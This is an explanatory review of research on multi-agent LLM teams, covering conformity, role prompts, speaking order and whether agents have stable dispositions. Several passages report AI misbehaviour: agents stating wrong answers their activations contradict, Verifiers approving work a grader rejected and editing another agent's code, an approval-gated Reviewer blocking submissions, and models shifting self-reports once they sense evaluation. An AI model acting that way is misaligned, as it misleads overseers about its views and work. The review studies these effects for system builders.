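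Part of this gap exists because a chat message doesn't have to state an answer. In the private question, agents were also told to base their answer on their knowledge and the discussion, which may have led them to summarise what others had said. Huang and colleagues checked this by asking the same agents for their own view, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. So a reviewer that raises doubts in the discussion may already have accepted the wrong figure.

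In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, the prompt largely created the gap between agents' public statements and private opinions. It assigned each dissenter its private opinion and told it that it wanted to fit in. Conformity still ranged from 52% to 92% across the eight models after that instruction and the claim that most people supported the norm were removed. But the scoring counted neutral statements as conforming, so an agent that avoided the question raised the conformity rate.

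Instructions about tone can change how much agents appear to disagree without changing their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small groups of agents debate 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every type of group, an agent's first and last positions matched in over 92% of comparisons. A builder reading a hostile transcript could easily mistake the hostility for agents testing one another's views.

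Like the off-the-record statements, these private answers are responses to a prompt and need not show what an agent believes.

### Reading a fact that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead examined the model's activations. They first tried to read an agent's preferred multiple-choice letter from its activations at the moment it answered, but this failed. To test the method, they ordered agents to report a given letter regardless of their own answer. In 1,000 cases where they knew the two letters differed, the method never ranked the agent's own letter first. They therefore looked for a fact that the agent needs for its answer but never writes down.

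Such a fact occurs in a two-hop question, which takes two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model first has to get from the church to Spain and then from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the unstated premise, which Ni and Zou call the bridge. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. The agent completes the statement alone. Only questions that it gets right go further.
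2. Three scripted peers all assert the same wrong answer, such as Rome. They give no reasons, and nobody mentions Spain or Italy.
3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again.
4. At the point where the agent is about to write its new answer, Ni and Zou read its activations and check for Spain.

A model computes its activations in successive layers, and only the last layer yields the probabilities for the next token. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates how the activations at an earlier layer will affect that final output, and uses the estimate to rank every token in the vocabulary by how close the model is to producing it. A reading counts as a hit if "Spain" ranks among the top 100 of more than 128,000 tokens. Ni and Zou then subtract the hit rate for an unrelated country, so a score of 0.85 means that the hit rate for the premise was 85 percentage points higher.

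The table shows how often agents gave in to the three peers and how strongly the original premise still registered in those that did. In the last two columns, the agent could no longer see its own first answer.

| Model | Gave in (%) | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
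| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

So in three of the four models, agents that wrote the equivalent of "Rome" still clearly represented the equivalent of "Spain". The scores can't be used to rank the models, because Ni and Zou read different layers in each. The peers offered no argument that could have persuaded the agents that gave in.

### What the hidden answer changed

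The agent's first answer normally stays in its context, so the model could have worked back from "Madrid" to Spain. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced the first answer with the words "(answer submitted)". The premise still registered in all four models, including Llama. It also registered in a version where the agent had not answered before the peers spoke.

This control makes the word "retained" a little misleading, because the question was still in the agent's context and could have led it to Spain afresh. But having the question in context is not enough to produce a high score. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they believed, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, even though the question was still there. A high score therefore indicates that the model worked partway towards the right answer while writing the wrong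 one. We can conclude little from a low score, because an agent that follows an order may never do that work.

Hiding the first answer also changed how often agents gave in. With the same questions and peers, Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% to 89%, so its resistance had come mostly from seeing its own earlier answer rather than from knowing the fact. Llama's rate fell from 90% to 71%, so the effect can't be assumed for other models, and Ni and Zou call this comparison exploratory. Still, it suggests that if compaction removes the earlier verdict from the context of the editorial office's reviewer, the reviewer could go from resisting other agents to giving in, even though its role prompt is unchanged.

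### Why a represented premise is not a belief

An agent that believed the Sagrada Familia was in Spain should also use that fact to answer other questions, such as which language the guides there speak. Ni and Zou did not test other questions, but they did test whether the premise could still affect the answer, by strengthening it in the activations of agents that had given in. At the best setting, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. Gemma and Llama showed no comparable effect. The researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results, which inflates these figures.

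Agents that gave in also represented a premise behind their peers' answer, the equivalent of Italy, with scores of 0.40 and 0.16 in the two Qwen models and 0.21 in Gemma. On average, then, the activations contain traces of both the true view and the false one, so they do not show that the agents simply hid a true view behind a false statement. It is unclear whether individual agents held both views at once.

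The traces are also weak. If only the top ten tokens count as hits, the premise score falls to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the others. The four models are small and open, and they knew only 3% to 9% of the facts in the collection well enough for those facts to be used. No agent had a role beyond completing statements, so the experiment can't show whether a label such as "skeptic" would protect an agent's answer or its premise.

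### What a count of votes can show

If three agents vote for Rome after a discussion, the count correctly records their stated answers, but not how many of them were persuaded. Some may still represent the premise of the answer they dropped. Ni and Zou's result casts doubt on a unanimous vote as a measure of agreement, but it does not show that the majority's answer is wrong.

Counting agents' hidden votes instead of their stated ones did not generally give better results in free debates between three copies of each model. Ni and Zou compared the stated majority with a majority based on the answers that ranked highest in the agents' activations. After one round, the stated majority was right in 71% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, and the hidden majority in 69% to 79%. The hidden majority did clearly better only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B. In those rounds, many agents had switched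 to answers that none of their peers had given, so conformity does not explain why the stated majority did worse.

The larger problem with voting after a discussion is that the votes are no longer independent. Batra and colleagues estimate that three agents that have debated provide about as much independent information as one. All three agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that had reconsidered alone. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the majority was right on 77.35% of questions whether agents had read their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it took 57% more tokens.

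A harness can separate the two kinds of vote by recording each agent's verdict before and after it sees the others'. It can also collect a private and a public answer in every round, as in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026). The first verdicts are better to count when the agents all have the same documents, but the later ones may be better when one agent has found something new. Counting only first votes would have preserved the mistake of the reviewer that rejected the summary before seeing the corrected table.

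## Does assigning different roles change what the group produces?

Assigning different roles can change the tone of a group's discussion, its content or the final product, and each can change without the others. Most studies measure only one or two of these. If the builder of the editorial office makes one agent an enthusiast, another a skeptic and a third the editor-in-chief, the tone of the log will probably change, and the agents may raise new points. But the published summary, which is all that readers see, may still give a speed-up of 2.5.

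### Hostile teams and their results

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) varied the personalities of whole teams and measured how the agents talked and what results they got. Three agents wrote a computer game in a shared code file, five agents developed research ideas, and a buyer and a seller bargained over a product. In the main conditions, every agent on a team received the same adjectives, such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful", or their friendly opposites. These adjectives described an attitude but assigned no duties.

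The hostile adjectives raised disagreements from at most 2% of the coded contributions to about half for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3. The friendly adjectives hardly changed the conversation, though they roughly doubled the share of negotiations that ended in a deal for GPT-4o and Claude. A further prompt described each agent in milder terms, as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus".

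The table shows the results with no adjectives, then with the hostile prompt, then with the milder one. A milestone is a completed step of the project, as judged by a model.

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Negotiations ending in a deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 → 9.5 → 10.6 | 10.5 → 3.5 → 8.9 | 37 → 1 → 16 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 → 10.9 → 11.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 → 12.4 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
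| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 → 8.8 → 8.2 | 9.8 → 5.8 → 6.1 | 18 → 0 → 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 → 10.0 | 10.5 → 10.8 → 12.8 | 31 → 0 → 10 |

Hostility clearly hurt the research teams on every model except Claude, but in coding only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that hostility does less harm in coding because a program has to follow the rules of its language however rudely the agents discuss it. The coding results are too uncertain to establish this, since they come from five tasks and Claude's 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.94 standard deviations to a loss of 0.74. With the milder prompt, all four models completed fewer coding milestones than with no adjectives.

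In bargaining, the hostile prompt mostly affected whether agents accepted an offer. GPT-4o's hostile agents still moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% without the adjectives. But they almost never closed a deal, which is a worse result only if the deals were worth making.

The milder prompt is the closest of these to "skeptical reviewer". GPT-4o and Grok-3 produced no disagreements under this prompt while coding, and Grok-3's balance between exploring ideas and acknowledging them barely changed. But Grok-3 completed about two fewer coding milestones. If that drop is more than chance, the prompt changed what the group produced without visibly changing how the agents interacted.

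### What happens when the role instructions are removed?

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed the roles from a team while keeping the number of calls the same. In the team with roles, three copies of a model worked as Planner, Executor and Reviewer on mathematics and science problems for up to six cycles. If the Reviewer approved, the harness submitted the team's latest answer to an evaluator that had the solution. The evaluator either passed the answer, ending the run, or failed it and returned a hint. If the Reviewer did not approve, the team continued without feedback.

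In the role-free teams, all three agents had the same prompt, which told them only that they were solving the problem together. The third agent still decided when to submit. Without the roles, the division of labour largely disappeared, but the teams' first answers were no less accurate. After a wrong first answer, the role-free teams recovered more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark.

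The difference seems to come from the Reviewer's control over submission. Because it often withheld approval, its team received fewer verdicts and hints. Among teams with equal numbers of verdicts, recovery differed by only 0.9 percentage points, well within chance. Yang and colleagues then tested gemma-4 on 400 problems, keeping the role prompts but forcing a submission in every cycle, and recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The rule requiring the Reviewer's approval before submission was a larger problem than the Reviewer's judgment, though a builder who saw only the original results might have blamed its judgment.

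Wrong submissions carried no penalty in this experiment, and each one produced a hint. The Reviewer's restraint could be valuable if a wrong submission meant a published error. The comparisons of recovery were exploratory. Yang and colleagues also deleted the names and duties together and asked every agent for an answer, so the result applies to the role prompt as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

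A checker can also fail by being too lenient. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave software tasks to teams of a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier. When the Verifiers gave a verdict on work that an automatic grader had rejected, they approved it 49% of the time. On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, teams without a Verifier scored 5.5 points higher than full teams.

Removing an agent is a much larger change than removing its label, because it also removes the agent's calls and tools. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing an agent lowered the team's success in 91% of the cases tested. The biggest losses came from removing agents that other work depended on, such as the orchestrator that directed the others or the agent that wrote the code.

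Kim and colleagues also compared roles that existed only in the prompt with roles that the operating system enforced through file permissions. Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times under prompts alone and 72 times under enforcement. Enforcement changed which agents did the work, but the teams' pass rates did not differ significantly.

On average, full teams scored about the same as a single agent. They scored 15.7 points higher on the 20% of tasks where the single agent did worst, and lower on the tasks where it did well. That gain exaggerates how much teams help on hard tasks, since some of the single agent's low scores were probably due to bad luck, and any second attempt would have improved them.

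### Roles in a swarm that builds a game

Anthropic tested roles on a larger scale, with swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

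Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, steep learning curves, and speeds that did not suit human players.

The games were all so poor that any effect of the roles may not be visible in them. Coordination differed greatly between models, yet none produced a good game. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got few of their proposed code changes merged into the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs merged, but largely by keeping to their own files, while agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged their work. The roles may have changed coordination too, but Anthropic's figures for merging and sharing average the three prompts together, so they can't show differences between prompts.

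The prescribed roles were also types of team, so they were more like labels than the list of duties that helped most models in RI-Bench. The experiment therefore gives builders little reason to expect much from team names alone. A detailed division of labour might still help agents that could already make a playable game.

### An agent whose job is to disagree

Some of the strongest results for an assigned role come from medicine. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) added a "Catfish Agent", named after the story that a catfish keeps a tank of sardines moving, to teams answering hard clinical questions. This agent looks for overlooked diagnoses and weak reasoning, and challenges the others more forcefully when they agree too readily. A Moderator rates each case's difficulty, which determines how much freedom the Catfish Agent gets. The Moderator also makes the final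 decision.

The table shows results on one set of questions with GPT-4o. The last column gives the share of medium-difficulty cases in which the agents settled on an answer without discussion.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Settled without discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36 | 61.8 |
| Advises the Moderator only | 39 | 51.5 |
| Joins the team only | 44 | 33.3 |
| Does both, in a neutral tone | 45 | 23.3 |
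| Does both, with an adjusted tone | 50 | 17.1 |

The drop in silence is partly to be expected, because an agent that challenges its colleagues tends to get replies, so accuracy is the better test. The whole-number percentages suggest a set of about 100 questions. With so few, the five-point gain from the adjusted tone could easily be chance, though the full 14-point gain is less likely to be.

Besides disagreeing, the Catfish Agent adds extra model calls, can take on a medical specialty, and can propose its own answer. In one case, it joined as a kidney specialist and argued for adding the blood-pressure drug amlodipine, and the team adopted the suggestion. An agreeable kidney specialist with as many turns might have helped just as much. None of the five versions includes an extra agent without the instruction to dissent.

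The same doubt applies to the main comparison. Across nine sets of hard medical questions, the full system beat a single o3-mini, the model it ran on, by an average of 17 points, but the system used many model calls where the single o3-mini used one. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, nearly all of an apparent benefit of debate came from the chance to revise answers.

The Catfish Agent's instructions tell it what to look for and when to speak. Hostile adjectives such as "very distrustful" give no such guidance, and they did not improve results in a pilot in which Keluskar and colleagues gave them to just one agent on a team and varied its position. None of the 18 combinations of model, task and position that they report scored above the baseline given beside it, although they conclude that a hostile agent in the lead position can match or slightly exceed the baseline. GPT-4o research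 teams completed 9.7 milestones with the hostile agent in the first position and 4.2 with it in the second, compared with 10.5 without one.

### Reviewers defined by what they refuse to do

Bansal (2026), in *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review*, also gave reviewers specific things to look for. Claude Opus examined 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) through four "lenses": a Cynic, a Skeptic, a logician from the Indian Nyāya school and a Confucian. The prompt gave each lens a question to ask and something to refuse to do. For example, the Skeptic had to ask which claims were unverified and refuse to endorse anything without saying how credible it was.

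On 34 of the pull requests, Bansal compared these reviews with reviews from the same model given a short prompt calling it an "expert code reviewer". The short-prompt reviews did not include 51% of the lenses' findings. In one example, a change renamed resources that were already in use. The short-prompt review approved the new names and suggested updating the documentation, while the Nyāya lens's review warned that existing systems would still point to the old names.

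The duties probably explain this better than the philosophers' names do. The Nyāya instructions are to trace whether one thing still works after another has changed, and the Confucian instructions are to consider whether renaming breaks other code. These come close to describing the error in the example. Bansal did not test the effect of the names by deleting "Cynic", "Skeptic", "Nyāya" and "Confucian" from the prompt while keeping the questions.

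The four-lens prompt also called for two to five findings per lens, or eight to twenty per change, while the ordinary prompt set no number, so part of the 51% may come from a longer list. A second run of the ordinary prompt would probably also have added some new findings. All four lenses ran in a single pass of one model, so speaking order is not a likely explanation, and the study involves several roles but no group of agents.

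Bansal alone judged the 601 findings and counted no false positives. The lenses missed half of the issues human reviewers had raised. There is fairly good evidence that the prompt changed the content of the reviews, but the study did not measure whether the code improved.

### Who speaks last?

In a fixed procedure, each role has a position in the order. For example, a critic may always speak after an adviser, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. They use "role" to mean both an agent's viewpoint and its position. They studied position separately, in debates without role prompts, where ten agents answered alone, then read one another's solutions and answered again.

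Putting the correct solutions last raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic problems from 70.4% to 81.8%, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 41.2% to 64.0%. The number of agents and rounds stayed the same, so labels, duties and extra computation can't explain the gain. But the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose this order, and the order gave the agents some of that information.

Late speakers had more influence even when they were wrong. When the context already held 40 solutions for one side, adding 20 opposing ones after them was enough to change the outcome by 50%.

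Zhang and colleagues also tried an order that doesn't require knowing the correct answer, in which the solution most agents agree on comes last. It added 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the logic problems and 9.2 for a small DeepSeek model. But the DeepSeek debates reached 85.2%, while a simple vote among independent answers reached 86.8%.

If the editorial office's summaries improve after the builder adds a skeptic that always speaks last, the improvement could come from the agent's position rather than its role label. Moving the skeptic to the front, or putting an unlabelled agent last, would help separate the two effects.

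### Agents that differ without assigned roles

An agent labelled "coordinator" that coordinates well might have done so without the label. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models in a group chat to plan a project, such as a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The system prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Two judge models coded messages for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing, making small talk and giving technical detail.

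The agents developed clearly different behaviour profiles. Their average cosine similarity was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same mix of behaviours, compared with 0.85 among eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The groups also contained a model that always failed to respond, and in a few runs other agents took over its tasks or redistributed them.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects, although none of them assigned a role. Showing the agents one another's real model names raised the similarity to 0.77, and an empty system prompt raised it to 0.89. When agents worked alone, only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the coded behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups, partly because a lone agent has nobody to lead or agree with. El Kandoussi did not measure the quality of the plans, so the study doesn't show whether differentiation makes a group more effective.

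Agents on the same model can specialise too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents shared a forum and received an identical prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built their own tools, and some came to specialise in particular types of flaw.

The unlabelled control has to be a whole group with the same models, positions and tools as the labelled group. Comparing the labelled coordinator with the same model working alone would confuse the effect of the label with the effect of working in a group. Comparing it with unlabelled teammates that run on other models would confuse the effect of the label with differences between the models.

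### Shuffled and swapped labels

If a label causes a behaviour, moving the label to another agent should move the behaviour too. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports such a test with labels that named each agent's model family. Agents formed factions along these labels, even when the experimenters gave them the wrong family names. Arbitrary colour names also produced factions, while unlabelled agents did not cluster. A label alone can evidently change how a group organises itself, although a colour name doesn't imply any duties, as a role label such as "reviewer" does.

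Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that changed only the role label attached to a false claim. The rate at which a single agent explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. Because the experiment measured one agent's responses, it doesn't show what a group would produce.

*ExRole* (2026) describes a fuller design that moves roles between agents and changes the speaking order. Over 3,600 episodes, predicting an agent's actions from its role as well as its identity and the stage of the discussion reduced the prediction error by about 19%. These roles were learned rather than named in a prompt, but the same design would work for prompted labels.

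Removing descriptions from prompts has had very different effects across models. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), deleting the agents' personality attributes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 13.6% in abstract algebra and 21.6% in philosophy. The same deletion hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy but made its results less stable.

Builders can also keep the roles and change which models fill them. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), randomly assigning models to debate roles sometimes worked better than using one model for every role and sometimes worked worse. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to their three roles. The rankings of these combinations correlated only weakly across random seeds (0.09 to 0.28), so a combination that wins once may have done so largely by chance.

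## What evidence would show that an agent has a stable disposition?

A reviewer that rejects one flawed summary may have done so by chance. Calling the reviewer "skeptical" as a description of its character also makes a claim about summaries it has not seen. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. Their usual example is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

### What is a disposition?

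The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes everyday words such as "fragile" from fuller descriptions such as "disposed to break when struck", which state a trigger and a response. "Skeptical" is an everyday word, so someone has to turn it into a fuller description before testing for it. It could mean "disposed to object when a figure in the summary contradicts the table" or "disposed to object when a claim has no source", and a reviewer might have either tendency without the other.

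On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do *M* in condition *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* occurred. Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample. A fragile glass may not break when struck if it is wrapped in thick packing. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound enough to tear it apart. A dead wire would conduct electricity when touched if a device made it live just before any contact.

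All three cases can arise in the editorial office. Confident colleagues may keep a skeptical reviewer from objecting, as the packing keeps the glass from breaking. A harness that rejects every summary without an attached table could make a careless reviewer look skeptical. And a reviewer may become strict only because a batch of papers looks like a test, so that the attempt to measure strictness produces it, as with the wire.

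Philosophers disagree about whether a glass protected by packing is still disposed to break when struck. David Lewis leaned towards saying, more specifically, that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. Builders can describe agents with the same specificity. The description "objects to contradicted figures when it works alone" can be true of a reviewer that gives way when it works with others, and a builder learns more from it than from a verdict on whether the reviewer is "really" skeptical.

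Manley and Wasserman's account allows dispositions to come in degrees. An object is disposed to do *M* in *C* if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of *C*-cases. This suits agents, whose output varies from run to run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, it is difficult to make sense of proportions of possible cases. A builder can partly avoid this difficulty by specifying the cases, such as last year's submissions to the editorial office, but the claim about the agent's disposition then covers only similar work.

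### What would have the disposition?

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair is disposed to respond to their meeting. The choice does not matter in simple cases, but it can matter when the meeting would itself change him or the disc.

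An agent's skepticism could belong to the model, to the model with its prompt, or to the whole harness, including its tools, memory and other agents. If it belongs to the model, the role label helps trigger it, and the claim is that this model tends to object more when its prompt calls it a skeptic. If it belongs to the model with its prompt, then strictly speaking, rewording the prompt creates a different agent, and the builder has to show that similar prompts produce similar behaviour. If it belongs to the whole harness, a new note in memory can also create a different agent, even when the prompt stays the same.

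What counts as evidence against a stable disposition depends on whether the disposition is attributed to the model with its prompt or to the model in a particular harness. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a list of duties helped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash far more in one harness than in another. This is evidence against a disposition of the model with its prompt, but the model could still have a stable disposition within a particular harness.

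Whether peers can change an agent's disposition depends on whether "agent" means the model with its prompt or the running system, including its context. Peers can change the running system because their messages stay in its context. They cannot destroy a disposition of the model with its prompt, because if the harness deletes everything they wrote, the model receives its original input again and its original tendency returns.

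### The dispute over persons and situations

Psychologists have long argued about whether people have stable dispositions. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel challenged the view that broad traits predict what a person will do in a particular situation. Researchers still cite him for an upper limit on the correlation between trait scores and behaviour, but give different figures. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit near 0.20, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts it around 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% of the variance in behaviour unexplained.

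The main reply is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) cites Epstein's demonstration in 1979 that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions. If single occasions correlate with one another at *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* occasions:

*r*ₙ = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Averaging over many occasions can reveal a tendency that hardly shows in any one act. If the correlation between single occasions is *r* = 0.2, the average of 10 occasions has a reliability of 0.71, and the average of 50 has a reliability of 0.93.

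Even when average behaviour is stable, the next act can be hard to predict. *How Stable, Really?* summarises work by Fleeson and Gallagher, who found that people's trait levels predicted their average behaviour, but that each person's behaviour varied more over time than people differed from one another. Behaviour can also be stable over time because situations repeat, as when somebody acts the same way in the same meeting every Monday.

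Later theories allow for the influence of both person and situation. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* describes a proposal to treat a trait as the whole distribution of a person's acts across occasions. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that the stable part of personality is a pattern of responses to situations, so a person might be reliably talkative with friends but quiet with superiors. According to *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, Fleeson eventually declared the dispute over because both contribute.

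The skeptical reviewer can behave consistently on average and still reach the wrong verdict on the one summary that matters. A pattern of objecting when alone and accepting when other agents are present could also be a stable disposition.

### The label and the agent's description of itself

A role label records only what the builder asked for. If an agent labelled a skeptic says it is skeptical, this rules out the possibility that the role text never reached the model or had no effect on it. But the agent may just be repeating its prompt.

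*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared how 12 instruction-tuned models described themselves with how they behaved. The models answered two standard questionnaires, one of them on the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then did tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour. In one, the model chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that some brought rewards and others penalties. In another, it judged a moral dilemma, read a user's contrary opinion and judged again. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

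Han and colleagues also gave the models personas. An agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness, but its effect on yielding to the user was small and inconsistent across three ways of writing the prompt. These results are stronger evidence against the questionnaires than against stable behaviour, because a model could yield to users very reliably even if its questionnaire answers described it badly. The study included no reasoning models, and its largest Qwen model was an exception, as 82% of its associations matched the human direction.

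Several of the same researchers then asked whether the questionnaire was too broad. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four tasks, replacing general statements with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this card game. When a model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, its answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.40 on average across three of the tasks, similar to the figure for people. The correlations for Big Five answers stayed near zero.

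When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, though, the model can read its own answers before it acts. Moving the task to a separate conversation lowered the correlation between self-reports and behaviour only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for yielding to others. The self-reports about yielding stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), while the behaviour did not (−0.02). The questionnaire had been changing the behaviour it was meant to measure. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Adding character descriptions made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the link to behaviour in any of the other nine.

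On the fourth task, which measured stereotyped associations, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias was linked to more bias. The correlation was −0.59 in one conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. A self-description can therefore predict behaviour even when it describes that behaviour incorrectly.

The absence of a correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour does not disprove a disposition either. A reviewer that rejected every flawed summary under every setting would be stable, but nothing could correlate with its behaviour because that behaviour would never vary. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also cites evidence that questionnaire answers shift towards socially desirable traits once a model can infer that it is being evaluated. A builder who still wants to question the reviewer should ask about a specific duty, in a separate session from the work, and treat the answer only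 as a hypothesis to test.

### One transcript

A transcript of real work rules out an agent that only talks about skepticism and never objects to anything. But the agent's stated reasons, stated decision and action are separate kinds of evidence that sometimes conflict.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked whether agents' actions matched their stated decisions in Texas hold'em poker, where a simple rule can compare a hand's chance of winning with the price of staying in. When agents wrote their decision on a marked line, their action differed from it in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When software inferred the decision from the free text of two of the models, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26%, because the reasoning mentioned several options and the software often picked the wrong one.

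The agents' reasons were less dependable than their decisions. In a version where agents had to write out their estimates and the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule it had just restated in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11%. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3%. Similarly, a reviewer may reliably submit the verdict it announces even if that verdict doesn't follow from the errors it listed.

Haiku played more passively than its rule required in 217 of the 218 cases, so it seems to have a cautious disposition that no label mentioned. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved these errors, but 96% of the remaining ones were still passive. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because the rule may have called for a raise in most hands, which would have given Haiku more chances to err passively than aggressively.

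Wang also tried a persona, a "tight-aggressive" player who folds marginal hands and bets strongly on good ones. Haiku's decisions matched the reference rule 55.5% of the time with this persona and 53.1% with a plain prompt, a difference well within chance. Wang treats this as a hint that the persona hardly changed behaviour, but the match rate can't show whether it did, because a player who folds more and raises more could match the rule just as often as before.

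People and models also have trouble recognising which trait a transcript shows. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on replies written for a given persona. When the wrong alternative was the opposite trait, such as low instead of high agreeableness, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 97% of cases. When the alternatives involved a different trait, such as extraversion, it ranked the correct pairing of persona and reply above two near misses in only about 45% of cases. Part of this drop occurs because beating two alternatives is harder than beating one, but on single pairs its score still fell from 98.5% to about 79%. A judge could similarly mistake a review that is only rude or long for a skeptical one.

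Li and colleagues propose a method called PRISM, which replaces the overall judgment with three narrower ones about the reply's intent, its treatment of the other person and its use of language. For each, a model estimates the probability that the reply fits the persona, and PRISM averages the three. With PRISM, Qwen2.5 as the judge got 68.2% of near-miss cases fully right, up from 36.5%. Some of that gain may come from finer scores, which leave fewer ties. All three judgments concern how a reply reads, so they measure role fidelity, not role integrity.

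### Repeated runs, with a worked example

One objection says little about how often an agent objects. An agent that objects to only 5% of flawed summaries has a 5% chance of objecting in a single trial. To have the same chance of objecting in ten trials out of ten, it would need a rate of about 74%. Repeated runs therefore make luck a less likely explanation. They should cover many summaries, because ten runs on one summary show only how the agent treats that summary. They should also include sound work and an unlabelled control, as in the following example.

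The numbers are invented. The unlabelled agent objects to 50% of flawed work and 20% of sound work, while the same model labelled "skeptic" objects to 80% of flawed work and 70% of sound work. The last two columns use the earlier reviewer measures, *d′* for how well an agent tells flawed work from sound work and *c* for how reluctant it is to object.

| Agent | Objects to flawed work (%) | Objects to sound work (%) | Difference (points) | *d′* | *c* |
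|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| "Skeptic" | 80 | 70 | 10 | 0.32 | −0.68 |

The label made the agent object more often but left it worse at telling flawed summaries from sound ones. Given 100 of each, the unlabelled agent objects 70 times and is right 50 times, while the skeptic objects 150 times and is right 80 times. Counting both missed errors and false alarms, the unlabelled agent makes 70 mistakes and the skeptic makes 90. The skeptic's approvals are also slightly less informative, because it is 1.5 times as likely to accept a sound summary as a flawed one, compared with 1.6 times for the unlabelled agent.

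A builder who tested only flawed work would have seen the rate rise from 50% to 80% and might have concluded that the label improved the reviewer. If the rates hold up, the label created a tendency to object rather than a tendency to find errors.

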